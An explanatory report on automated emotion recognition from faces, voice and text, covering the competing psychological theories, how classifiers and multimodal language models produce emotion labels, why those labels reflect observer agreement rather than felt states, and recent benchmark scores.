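# Automated emotion recognition from faces, voice and text: how it works, how accurate it is, and the scientific critique

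## What it means to read an emotion without asking

Automated emotion recognition is the use of software to infer how a person feels from facial movements, the sound of the voice, written words, or data from a phone or wearable device. Unlike a questionnaire, it doesn't involve asking the person anything. Companies sell such software for uses such as call centers, market research, driver monitoring and job interviews. This definition includes text, but the European Union's AI Act uses a narrower one tied to biometric data.

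In a hypothetical call center, a customer disputes a bill, the worker's voice gets higher and louder, and the word "frustrated" appears beside the worker's name on a supervisor's screen. Products of this kind are already on sale. According to *Behaviour and emotion analytics to transform your call centre*, Deloitte's web page for TrueVoice, the software analyzes the tempo, amplitude, pitch and tone of every call to help a company understand how its customers and agents "are really feeling".

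The word on the screen could stand for any of three claims:

- The voice rose. A microphone and some signal processing can settle this.
- A listener would call it frustration. To check, one plays the recording to several people and counts how many choose that word.
- The worker felt frustrated. Neither the microphone nor the listeners can settle this, and the obvious person to consult is the worker.

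Each claim can be true while the next is false. The worker may have raised their voice because the line was bad. Listeners may hear frustration in someone who was enjoying the argument. An experienced agent can also be thoroughly frustrated but speak in a level voice, without the signs that a machine or a listener would go by. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (Al-Shawaf, Lewis and Acevedo, 2026) lists the difference between emotions and their expressions among the distinctions that emotion researchers sometimes overlook.

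The software has to reason backwards from the voice to the feeling. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence on faces, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this a reverse inference, meaning that one infers a state from a sign it supposedly caused. They write it as a conditional probability, such as p(anger | scowl), the probability that a person is angry given that the person scowls. This is easy to confuse with p(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our worker is frustrated on 10 calls in every 100 and raises their voice on 6 of those 10. On the other 90 calls, the worker raises it 18 times for other reasons. Frustration then makes a loud voice three times as likely (60 percent against 20), yet the worker is frustrated on only 6 of the 24 loud calls, or one in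 four. Psychologists judge such inferences by their reliability, specificity, generalizability and validity, criteria that matter most when assessing the laboratory experiments.

### Affect, emotions and labels

*Affect* is the felt side of experience. Psychologists' simplest description of it uses two scales, *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels) and *arousal* (how activated or calm it feels). Someone dozing in the sun and someone whose team has just scored are both high in valence but differ in arousal. Barrett and colleagues point out that affect is present in every waking moment, including the many that nobody would describe as emotional.

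An *emotion category* is a named kind of emotion, such as anger or fear. Its instances may differ from one another. For example, anger at a parking ticket and anger at a betrayal may have little in common besides the name.

The *felt state* is what a person is experiencing, as distinct from how they look or sound. The usual evidence for it is *self-report*, the person's own statement of what they feel or felt. The faults of self-report are the best argument for reading emotions without asking. People have to put a feeling into words, which some find very hard (a condition called alexithymia), and they can be in an emotional state without noticing it. In *Facial Expression and Emotion* (1993), Paul Ekman, the American psychologist whose work on faces shaped this field, warned researchers against relying on questionnaires alone, because people can misrepresent their emotions convincingly in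 speech while brief facial or vocal signs sometimes give them away. Infants cannot fill in a questionnaire at all.

The argument would be stronger if there were a third measure to check both the face and the statement against, but there currently isn't one. Barrett and colleagues report that no measurement of the heart, skin or brain, alone or in combination, has distinguished one emotion category from another in a way that replicates across studies. Self-report therefore remains the most direct evidence of what a person feels, despite its faults.

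An *observer label* is the emotion that someone else assigns to a face, a voice clip or a text. Engineers often train systems on observer labels and test them against other observer labels. They call these labels the *ground truth*, and they call a system accurate when its output matches them. Barrett and colleagues prefer the term "agreement", because a group of people can agree about a face and all be wrong about what the person feels.

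Psychologists can describe facial movements without inferring emotion by using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and his collaborator Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks visible facial movement into *action units*, each of which corresponds to the contraction of one muscle or a group of muscles. Action unit 1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, and action unit 4 lowers the brows. Human coders train for weeks, then go through photographs or video frame by frame, noting which units are present and how strongly. A coder records that the brows came down without judging whether the person was angry, puzzled or looking into the sun. Similarly, this report uses *facial configuration* for a set of movements, such as a scowl, without making any claim about its meaning.

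### Why valence matters most, and why products report categories

Some people who want to read emotions, such as nurses and designers of patient, helpful chatbots, simply want to give others more pleasure and less displeasure. They most need to know valence. They need its direction to tell whether things are going well for the person, and its degree to tell whether a change has helped.

The best-known products of the 2010s returned emotion categories instead. Microsoft's Emotion API, which other companies' programs could use to analyze images of faces, returned eight (quoted by Barrett and colleagues from the product's description): anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. These categories indicate valence only roughly. Surprise can be welcome or dreadful, and fear can be enjoyable, as on a roller coaster. Awe, which researchers have since added to the emotions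 they study, can come with or without a sense of threat. *The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026) cites work in which the threatening kind differed from the rest in how it felt and how it affected people's well-being. Category names also leave out intensity. Ekman's "anger" ranges from annoyance to rage, and a nurse would respond very differently to each.

Emotion categories can add useful information to valence, though they cannot replace it. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, recalled that he first believed a pleasant–unpleasant scale was enough to capture the differences among emotions, but gave up that belief when the data on faces did not fit. Fear and anger may be equally unpleasant, but someone deciding how to respond to a customer may need to tell them apart, because a frightened customer needs reassurance and an angry one may need a refund.

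Some vendors do offer a single scale. Teloz's *AI Sentiment Analysis*, a page advertising call-center software, describes a sentiment score that triggers an alert when it falls below a threshold, so that a supervisor can listen in or whisper advice to the agent. This looks more like valence, but the score still measures how negative the customer's words and tone sound. Inferring what the customer feels from them requires as much of a leap as it did for "frustrated".

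### Two accounts of why faces vary

How far we can trust that step depends partly on what emotions are, which psychologists disagree about. Most of the debate has been about faces.

*Basic emotion theory*, associated with Ekman, holds that emotions such as anger, fear and disgust are separate states that evolved because they helped our ancestors deal with recurring problems like danger and loss. Ekman listed nine characteristics of a basic emotion, including a quick onset, a short duration, a tendency to arise involuntarily and, most important for software, a distinctive signal shared by all humans.

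Ekman and Friesen described more than 60 anger expressions, though critics sometimes wrongly present Ekman's view as the belief that everyone scowls when angry. He compared the expressions to a theme with variations. In all of them the brows come down and together, the upper eyelid rises and the lips tighten, while other movements vary with the intensity of the anger, its cause, and whether the person is trying to control it. He attributed the theme mostly to evolution and much of the variation to learning. Newer accounts define emotions even more loosely. *What Is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic*, which Ekman wrote with Daniel Cordaro, describes each emotion word as the name of a family of related states. Keltner and Monroy write that emotion categories have no defining essence and that their members vary with the individual and the culture.

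Basic emotion theorists explain an angry person's smile by saying that something has interfered with the expression of anger. The person may be regulating it deliberately, as when people suppress what they feel, or following a *display rule*, a cultural norm about who may show which emotion to whom, and when. On this account, the level-voiced call-center agent feels ordinary anger but is following the employer's display rule.

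Constructionist psychologists offer a different account of emotion. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026) summarizes the best-known version, Barrett's theory of constructed emotion. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its sensations mean and what the body will need to do. Signals from inside the body give rise to affect, a feeling with some degree of pleasantness (valence) and activation (arousal). Affect becomes an emotion such as anger or fear when the brain interprets it in the current situation, using concepts learned from past experience and from other people. A pounding heart can therefore be part of either stage fright or excitement.

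If emotions come about in this way, there is no reason to expect every instance of anger to share a facial pattern. Angry people may shout, cry, go quiet or smile, depending on the situation. According to Barrett and colleagues, expressions inherently vary with the place, the company, the culture, and even how the person has slept and what memories come to mind. So a constructionist would say that the agent's level voice is what anger is like for this person, at this desk with a customer on the line, rather than a sign that the agent is hiding it.

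Some theories fall in between. Appraisal theorists, for example, hold that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates a situation, such as by seeing it as a loss or a danger. On this view, the same emotion can arise in many ways and come with many facial expressions.

Both camps accept that angry people do not always scowl. They disagree about whether each emotion still has a recognizable core expression despite the variation. If it does, better cameras and some knowledge of local norms for showing emotion might allow software to detect it. Otherwise, the software needs to know the situation and the person's habits, however well it reads the face.

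Neither side has fully tested its own account. Ekman conceded in 1992 that nobody had checked whether people across cultures agree more about the themes than about the variations, as the theory implies they should. Barrett and colleagues observe that experiments nearly always test the idea of fixed expressions against chance, and seldom against a specific rival prediction about context. Evidence that faces vary a great deal does not show what makes them vary. Researchers have not reached a consensus either. Barrett and colleagues see one emerging in favor of variability, but they also cite a 2014 survey in which 119 of 149 emotion researchers said there was compelling evidence for universal facial or vocal signals of some emotions. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how researchers asked the questions in cross-cultural studies.

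Many technology companies adopted a third view, cruder than either theory, in which each emotion has one facial expression that is the same everywhere. Microsoft said that people communicate the emotions it listed "cross-culturally and universally" with particular facial expressions. Ekman's own papers give reasons for caution about this view. He found that amusement, relief, pride and several other positive emotions share a single kind of smile, so an observer has to tell them apart from the context. He also described people who report an emotion and respond physically with no visible change in their faces, and people who put on an expression to deceive or to illustrate a story. He wrote that the classic experiments, in which people judge photographs of faces with everything else removed, reveal "what the face can signal, not what information it typically does signal."

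### From photographs to general-purpose models

When Ekman began work in 1965, most psychologists thought the face was a poor source of information and that its expressions were largely local convention. Silvan Tomkins, almost alone in disagreeing, encouraged Ekman to study it, and encouraged Carroll Izard to run similar studies without telling either about the other. Both found high agreement across literate cultures about which emotion words fit which photographs. Ekman and Friesen then studied a community in New Guinea that had not seen films or magazines, and reported agreement there too. The work revived interest in emotion as a research subject, but it may also have skewed the research. *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 article on the neuroscience of expression, suggests that the long dominance of basic emotion theory contributed to a focus on how people perceive faces rather than how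 they move their own. As a result, engineers had plenty of labeled pictures but much less data on what people's faces do when they feel something.

Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the engineering side of the field in the 1997 book *Affective Computing*, where Picard argued for computers that can recognize and respond to their users' emotions. Picard later co-founded Affectiva, one of the companies that sold facial emotion analysis in the 2010s. Microsoft's service appeared in the same decade. Voice products developed over the same period. In 2016, MIT News described Cogito, another company with roots at MIT, whose software tracked the voices of customers and agents and gave feedback during the call.

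These were specialized tools, each with its own list of outputs. They are now optional, because anyone can give a general-purpose AI model a photograph, a recording or a message and ask how the person feels. Microsoft's service was limited to eight labels, but a general-purpose model may answer with a paragraph that accounts for the setting and includes a second guess in case the first is wrong.

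## How software turns faces, voices and words into emotion labels

A passenger at an airport gate hears an announcement and says "Great, another delay" in a flat voice, with a slight smile, while a friend films on a phone. Most English speakers would take the remark as sarcastic, though they might disagree about whether the passenger is angry, resigned or amused. Programs that analyze the face, voice or words could return quite different answers. The outputs below are invented but plausible. Valence and arousal run from −1 to 1.

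| Program | Input | Illustrative output |
|---|---|---|
| Action-unit detector | Face | Raised lip corners, weak |
| Face classifier | Face | Happiness 53%, neutral 32%, contempt 10%, anger 5% |
| Face regression | Face | Valence +0.3, arousal −0.2 |
| Voice model | Recording | Valence −0.1, arousal −0.5 |
| Word lexicon | Transcript | Valence +0.1 |
| Text classifier | Transcript | Annoyance 70%, neutral 15%, joy 15% |
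| Prompted language model | Transcript | "Annoyance" |
| Multimodal language model | Video, sound and transcript | "Sarcastic, mildly annoyed, perhaps amused" |

### From a face to a label

A face program first finds the face with a detector, now usually a neural network, which draws a box around it and marks landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates and scales the picture to put the landmarks in standard positions, and crops it to a small square, often 112 or 224 pixels on a side, which removes the departure board and the groaning queue. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, warns that alignment errors carry through to the result. With a smile as slight as the passenger's, a small error in the position of the mouth could matter.

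Some programs next estimate FACS action units. For the passenger, a detector might report action unit 12, which pulls up the lip corners, at low intensity. The software assigns an emotion label only when it applies a further rule or classifier, such as one that turns action unit 12 into "happiness". *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, the supplement to Barrett and colleagues' review, points out that researchers often skip over this step. They call action units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together an expression of anger, though they have observed only a lowered brow, a raised upper lid, a tightened lid and tightened lips.

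According to the supplement, action-unit detectors have had relatively little data to learn from because coding a very large collection of images by hand would take years and cost millions of dollars. Differences between people's resting faces also make detection harder. One older technique measured how far points on the face had moved from a neutral position, and it worked better when the neutral picture showed the same person. Without such a picture, the passenger's slight smile is hard to distinguish from a mouth that turns up at rest.

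Most researchers therefore train a network to go directly from pixels to an emotion category. This was the main task in 104 of the studies that Georgiou and colleagues surveyed, against 10 for action-unit detection. The network's last layer produces one number for each category, called a *logit*, which can be of any size. A function called *softmax* converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z(k) is the logit for category k, its probability is

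p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all the categories. Say the passenger's logits are 2.0 for happiness, 1.5 for neutral, 0.3 for contempt and −0.4 for anger. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48, 1.35 and 0.67, which add up to 13.89. Dividing each by that total gives the 53, 32, 10 and 5 percent in the table.

Since the percentages must add up to 100, they depend on which categories the engineers chose. If the engineers removed contempt and left the other logits unchanged, happiness would rise from 53 to 59 percent for the same face. The classifier also can't output "annoyed but amused" unless someone has made it a category.

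To make a network return valence and arousal instead, engineers replace the softmax layer with two numerical outputs and train the network to match annotators' ratings of pictures. This *regression* avoids forcing a faint smile into a category, but it gets no closer to measuring what the person feels. Georgiou and colleagues stress that the ratings in the standard collections describe valence and arousal as perceived from the face. They reserve the term "facial affect recognition" for attempts to infer a hidden state such as felt emotion, pain or depression.

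Before about 2013, engineers designed the measurements by hand, such as descriptions of skin texture or distances between landmarks. Convolutional networks, which learn their own image features from small neighboring patches, then became the main method. They made up 73 percent of the surveyed studies published up to 2022, and about a third of those published since 2023. Many newer systems use transformers, which can relate distant parts of the face to each other directly, or vision-language models, which engineers train to match pictures with text. A vision-language model can compare the passenger's face with the sentences "this is a face image of happiness" and "this is a face image of anger", and return whichever fits better.

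### What the network learns from its labels

Engineers need many thousands of labelled pictures to set the network's internal weights. In early laboratory collections, people posed expressions on instruction, and the instruction became the label. For pictures taken from the web, several people usually judge each face, and the majority's choice becomes the label (Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti, 2026, *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*). In both cases, the label is assigned without asking the person in the picture what they felt.

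The usual training objective is *cross-entropy*. For a picture with a single label, it equals −log p(label), where p is the softmax probability the network gave that label. With natural logarithms, the loss for the passenger's picture would be about 0.6 if the annotators had chosen happiness, 1.1 for neutral and 2.3 for contempt. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with more pictures until the loss stops falling.

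The formula tells us where this process leads. Let q(k) be the share of annotators who would give label k to pictures like this one. The average loss is then

L = −Σ q(k) log p(k).

L is the sum of two parts. The first, the entropy of q, reflects how much the annotators disagree, and the network cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when p(k) equals q(k) for every label. The network's best possible output is therefore the annotators' own distribution of answers. The passenger's feelings are not in the formula, so they affect the result only if they changed the face in a way that changed what annotators said about it.

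At best, a confidence score of "Happiness 53%" means that 53 percent of faces like the passenger's carry the label "happiness". It does not mean that the passenger is 53 percent happy or has a 53 percent chance of feeling happy. If 100 delayed passengers have the same slight smile, annotators who see only the cropped faces might label 53 of them happy, while only 10 of the passengers would say they were pleased. A network that outputs 53 percent for these faces is perfectly calibrated to its labels, but it overstates the number of happy passengers about fivefold.

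Majority voting makes the score even harder to interpret. Cardia Neto and colleagues cite an agreement rate of around 60 percent between annotators of AffectNet, a widely used collection of face pictures. If six in ten annotators would call each smile of a certain kind happy, and enough of them vote, the majority label will be "happy" almost every time. A network trained on the majority labels then minimizes its loss by scoring these smiles as nearly 100 percent happy, instead of the 60 percent it would learn from individual votes. Cardia Neto and colleagues compare giving each face a single label to making people label a cyan object either green or blue. They propose describing each face as a mixture of emotions, estimated from its valence and arousal ratings. To check the mixtures, they had people rate a sample of faces with a separate slider for each emotion. A network trained on such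 mixtures can represent a face that looks both amused and annoyed, though it still describes how the face looks to others.

Cross-entropy works with any labels, so the same network trained on self-reports would learn to predict self-reports. Georgiou and colleagues mention one task of this kind, in which the people in the videos rated the intensity of their own reactions. Self-reports are harder to collect because someone has to ask each person at the time, whereas annotators can label an old film clip at any time.

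### Voice: tone mixed with words

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. Older voice programs cut it into short frames and calculated features for each one. *Pitch* follows how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and *energy* corresponds roughly to loudness. *Jitter* and *shimmer* capture small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration to the next. *Spectral* features describe how the sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies, which helps distinguish a dull voice from a sharp one. A classifier then learned which combinations of features went with which labels. In the passenger's voice, such a program would measure a narrow range of pitch and little energy. These measurements fit low arousal, but they do little to show whether the passenger is bored, exhausted or making a dry joke.

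Engineers now often start from a *self-supervised* speech model, which learns from recordings without human labels. In this first stage of training, an algorithm hides stretches of speech and adjusts the network until it can fill in the gaps. In *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022) describe how their group adapted one such model, a version of wav2vec 2.0 already trained on 63,000 hours of speech. They added a small final layer that averages the network's output over a clip and converts it into scores for arousal, valence and *dominance* (how far the speaker seems in control). They then trained the model further on about 84 hours of podcast speech that people had rated on those scales. Researchers still use this type of model in 2026.

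A model trained to fill gaps in speech has to learn something about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. The thesis *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) argues that this training favors the content of speech over its expressive sound. A model sold as a tone analyzer may therefore also respond to words.

To test for this, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues transcribed the podcast clips automatically and had a speech synthesizer read the transcripts in a neutral voice, so that any remaining emotion was in the words. They measured agreement with the original human ratings, using a coefficient that equals 1 for a perfect match. For arousal, agreement fell from 0.75 on the real recordings to 0.04 on the synthetic ones. For valence, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.39. The model's arousal estimates evidently came from the sound, but it could still make fairly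 good valence estimates from the words alone. This ability came from the emotion training, because agreement on valence for the synthetic speech was almost zero when the researchers left the pretrained layers as they were and trained only the final layer.

The model used words crudely. Positive words raised its valence estimates and negative words lowered them, but negation tended to lower them even in a negative sentence, where it should have raised them. The researchers suspect the model learned this from a coincidence in the training data, where clips with more negations had slightly lower ratings. With "Great, another delay", the flat sound might give low arousal, while "great" raises valence and "delay" lowers it, leaving the valence estimate near the middle of the scale.

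Using the speaker's words is consistent with a voice model's training objective, since the human raters could hear them too. But it creates a problem for anyone who treats tone as independent evidence. A call-center supervisor who sees negative voice and text scores may take them as two signs of an unhappy customer, when both partly reflect the same words.

Researchers can exclude words from a voice model. Wallbridge, Minixhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content*, built a self-supervised model of intonation, tempo and loudness. Its internal representations predicted listeners' labels, including emotion labels, considerably better than untransformed pitch, energy and voice-activity measurements did. Using such a model would at least make the voice score and the text score separate pieces of evidence about the passenger.

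### Text: from word lists to prompts

The simplest text programs look words up in a list. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) uses one that splits a transcript into words, finds each in a lexicon of human ratings for valence, arousal and dominance, and averages the ratings. With invented valence ratings of +0.8 for "great", 0 for "another" and −0.5 for "delay", the passenger's sentence scores +0.1, or slightly pleasant. Words missing from the lexicon contribute nothing, so a bare "Okay." or "What?" may get no score.

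Many lexicon programs add rules for negation. When "not" appears shortly before "great", the program reverses or shrinks the score for "great". Similar rules strengthen a score after "very". These rules don't detect the passenger's sarcasm, because the passenger hasn't negated anything. Recognizing it requires knowing that travelers dislike delays and that "another" suggests a growing grievance.

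A fine-tuned classifier can learn such patterns from examples. Engineers take a language model trained on a large amount of general text, add a softmax layer, and train the resulting classifier with cross-entropy on sentences that people have labeled. If enough of those sentences are complaints that begin with "Great, another" and are labeled as annoyance, the classifier will probably give a new sentence with that opening the same label. When the labels come from readers, the classifier learns how a typical reader would interpret a sentence, so it would also label a sincere "Great, another" from an unusually cheerful traveler as annoyance.

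Users can ask a large language model for an emotion label without first training it to recognize emotions. Jing and Laban list the permitted labels in their shortest prompt and ask for one of them in a fixed format. A longer version adds cues for each label and an instruction for cases where words and voice disagree. A current model would very likely recognize "Great, another delay" as sarcasm, but the label it returns still depends on the list. If the prompt allows only anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the model will probably label mild annoyance as anger.

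Unlike the classifiers, these models are trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text that somebody wrote, though the loss is again cross-entropy. Companies then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. When one of these models labels the passenger's remark, it draws on how people have written about similar remarks, rather than on the votes of one panel of annotators. It has therefore learned far more about delays and sarcasm, but it has no extra information about this passenger. If the prompt includes a request for a confidence percentage, the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer.

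### Models that take in everything at once

Since the words, voice and face each leave something out, engineers increasingly give all three to one model. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a typical design in *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* One network, called an *encoder*, converts the cropped face video into numbers, and another does the same for the sound. The system condenses each stream over time and converts it into the format of the language model's *tokens*, the units in which the model processes text. It also creates a combined token that mixes face and voice using learned weights. The language model receives all of these tokens with the subtitle and an instruction, then generates an answer one token at a time. The answer might be "The character's emotional state is" followed by one or more emotion words.

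Training again uses cross-entropy, now averaged over the tokens of the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found that their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, put 98 percent of its probability on its top choice of token. Displaying this figure as a confidence score would badly mislead users, because it measures how predictable the next token is, and stock phrases are easy to predict.

Other designs keep more of the scene. Emotion-LLaMAv2, introduced in *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has no separate face detector, so the passenger's posture and surroundings could contribute to the answer.

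Combining channels can settle cases that no single channel could. The benchmark *TRIAD* (2026) includes a scene in which two colleagues sit before a pile of burnt toast and one says, "Sure, that was a really helpful suggestion." Depending on the version, the speaker's tone is sincere or sarcastic, and the face shows a warm smile or rolling eyes. By design, the three channels together point to one answer in each version. They may not do so for the passenger at the gate, whose smile could be amusement, politeness toward the staff or part of the sarcasm. All three fit the flat voice.

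In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models with an image, a sound and a sentence that each pointed to a different answer about emotion, animals, environments or music. Answers most often followed the image in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test condition, and sound was the weakest single influence in 18. Sound usually had more influence when it was a spoken statement. With Gemma 4, for example, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 0.9 to 25.4 percent when a spoken sentence replaced a natural recording. Piao and colleagues suggest that this is because many audio encoders come from speech recognition, where the aim is to recover the words.

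Tests on speech gave similar results. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used recordings of actors saying neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models they tried, identified the intended emotion from the audio in 35 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. *MuSaG* (2025), which tested German sarcasm, likewise found that multimodal models relied mainly on the text, whereas people used voice and face. However, *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) reports that models built specifically for emotion relied on audio, and attributes this partly to a large imbalance in how many tokens each channel supplies. The channel that takes priority therefore varies. Given the same ten seconds of video of the passenger,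 a model that relies on the image may output "amused", and one that relies on the words may output "annoyed".

Newer models make better use of sound, but not consistently. Jing and Laban tested a 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-audio with the longer of their two prompts. Adding the recording to the transcript raised its accuracy from 81 to 91 percent on scripted emotional sentences, but lowered it from 61 to 54 percent on dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. They also measured the gap between the emotional scores of the words and the voice in each clip. When the model had both inputs, a one-standard-deviation increase in that gap raised its odds of error by 15 to 25 percent, depending on the collection. Results for the other models they tested were less consistent. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) found a similar trade-off in one dataset, where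 adding audio to text led models to miss fewer sarcastic remarks but wrongly flag more sincere ones.

Whoever supplies the labels decides what counts as an error in these studies. Reliable annotation usually takes several people per clip, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify this in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* as a major reason good emotion data are scarce. Developers increasingly use other AI models to make up the shortage. Peng and colleagues combined 12 existing datasets into about 130,000 training clips. They kept the original category labels but had three AI models, including GPT-4o, write new descriptions of each clip, so a model trained on those descriptions learns to predict what other models would write.

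The clips are mostly performances. Seven of the 12 datasets come from films and television series, including *Friends*, and an eighth consists of actors recorded in a laboratory. When a sitcom character says "Great, another delay," annotators can label what the character seems to feel, and the script may make that quite clear. The category labels do not record what the actor felt while saying the line.

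## Benchmark tests: agreement with human observers

A benchmark is a shared collection of labeled examples that research teams use to test their systems. Teams train a system on one part of the collection, then run it on another part and compare its output with the labels. In nearly every emotion benchmark, observers assigned the labels, so a high score means that the system's output often matches the observers' labels.

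### How people make the labels

Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025), in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, describe ten years of work on a collection of natural English speech. They cut recordings from 6,007 podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds and used machine-learning models to find turns that were likely to be emotional. The collection may therefore lack emotional speech that such models miss. At least five people listened to each turn, chose the main emotion they heard, added any others, and rated valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. Crowd workers did the early rating. Trained students took over later, and the team checked their work every week and retrained anyone whose quality dropped. The final version contains 409 hours of speech from more than 3,600 speakers.

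The number of people who judge each item varies widely between collections. About 40 people labeled each picture in RAF-DB, a set of some 30,000 faces from the internet, according to *Faces or Models?* (2026). AffectNet has more than 400,000 hand-labeled faces, but most have a label from only one person. IEMOCAP, long a standard test for voice software, contains about 10,000 utterances by ten actors, and *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) lists only six annotators for the whole collection. For GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit comments, three to five raters read each comment and could choose several of 27 emotions, or neutral. If no two raters agreed on any emotion, two more judged the comment, according to *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

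Some collections record all the votes instead of only the majority's label, so a face can count as, say, six parts sad and four parts neutral. *OpenAHBU* (2026) describes one with ten votes per picture. When no label wins, researchers often discard the item. In the MSP-Podcast training data used in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), raters failed to agree on the main emotion in 15,932 of 84,044 clips, or 19 percent. The challenge organizers left such clips out of the test. A call-center product must also classify calls that listeners would disagree about, which makes its task harder than the test.

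The wording of the question matters too. For *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) relabeled 10,344 pictures from two older collections, whose labelers had been asked whether each picture evoked one suggested emotion. In the new study, 20 people per picture chose freely among eight emotions, and their most popular choice matched the old label on only 48 percent of the pictures. That figure exaggerates the problem, since the researchers selected about half of the pictures because an AI model had disputed the label. Still, when they showed new participants 120 of the mismatches, 57 percent of the answers favored the new label and 30 percent the old one. These labels describe what viewers felt rather than what someone in the picture seemed to feel, but anyone labeling faces must also choose between suggesting one emotion and offering the full list.

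### Accuracy, macro-F1 and concordance

*Accuracy* is the simplest measure:

accuracy = correct answers / all answers.

If labelers call 70 of 100 voice clips neutral, 20 happy and 10 angry, a program that always answers "neutral" is 70 percent accurate, although it never detects happiness or anger. That 70 percent is the *baseline*, the score of a trivial guess that a useful system must beat. Real collections can be just as lopsided. The training data that Lertpetchpun and colleagues used had 29,243 neutral clips and only 1,120 fearful ones.

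*F1* scores each category separately. For category k, let TP(k) be the number of clips that the program correctly puts there, FP(k) the number it wrongly puts there, and FN(k) the number it misses. Then

F1(k) = 2TP(k) / (2TP(k) + FP(k) + FN(k)).

*Macro-F1* is the plain average over all K categories, so rare emotions count as much as common ones:

macro-F1 = (1/K) Σ F1(k).

The program that always answers "neutral" has an F1 of 140/170, or 0.82, for neutral and 0 for the other two categories, so its macro-F1 is about 0.27. A program that gets 50 neutral, 13 happy and 7 angry clips right also has an accuracy of 70 percent. If it labels 12 neutral clips as happy and 8 as angry, and labels all the happy and angry clips it gets wrong as neutral, its macro-F1 is 0.64.

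For ratings on a scale, such as valence, researchers often use the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC). If x stands for the labels and y for the predictions,

CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²).

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) equals 1 when a program's predictions match people's ratings exactly and 0 when the program predicts the same value every time. Ordinary correlation measures only how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. If people rate three clips 2, 4 and 6 and the program predicts 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.8 because the program understates the differences between the clips.

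### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table below shows leading scores on widely used tests, with two older results for comparison. Georgiou and colleagues compiled the face scores, and Peng and colleagues tested multimodal models on IEMOCAP. The podcast scores come from the winners of the Interspeech 2025 challenge. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (*MEDUSA*, 2025) won for emotion categories, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues won for the three scales. The text scores come from *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) and from the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025).

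| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet (faces) | 7 categories | 68.4% accuracy |
| AffectNet (faces) | 8 categories | 68.5% accuracy (2020) |
| RAF-DB (faces) | 7 categories | 92.6% accuracy |
| Aff-Wild2 (video of faces) | Valence / arousal | CCC 0.55 / 0.62 |
| IEMOCAP (acted dialogue) | Emotion categories | 84.1% hit rate |
| MSP-Podcast (natural speech) | 8 categories | Macro-F1 0.43 |
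| MSP-Podcast (natural speech) | Arousal / valence / dominance | CCC 0.68 / 0.64 / 0.50 |
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 27 emotions and neutral | Macro-F1 0.46 (2020) |
| SemEval-2025 Task 11 (English text) | Several emotions at once | Macro-F1 about 0.82 |

Scores on still pictures of faces have almost stopped rising. The five best RAF-DB results span about half a percentage point, and the top score on AffectNet's eight categories is six years old. RAF-DB also looks easier than it is, because researchers usually test on the half of the collection that has a single basic label. On its 11 compound categories, such as "happily surprised", one system listed by Georgiou and colleagues had an average per-category accuracy of 55 percent.

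The ABAW competitions (Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild) use the Aff-Wild2 videos to test how well software labels individual frames. The tenth competition, in 2026, covered emotion categories, valence and arousal, and action units, as well as violence detection on videos from outside Aff-Wild2, according to *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026). The valence and arousal scores in the table come from different systems. The 2025 system with the best valence score reached only 0.39 on arousal, although its developers used a different division of the videos from the one used for the table's arousal score of 0.62.

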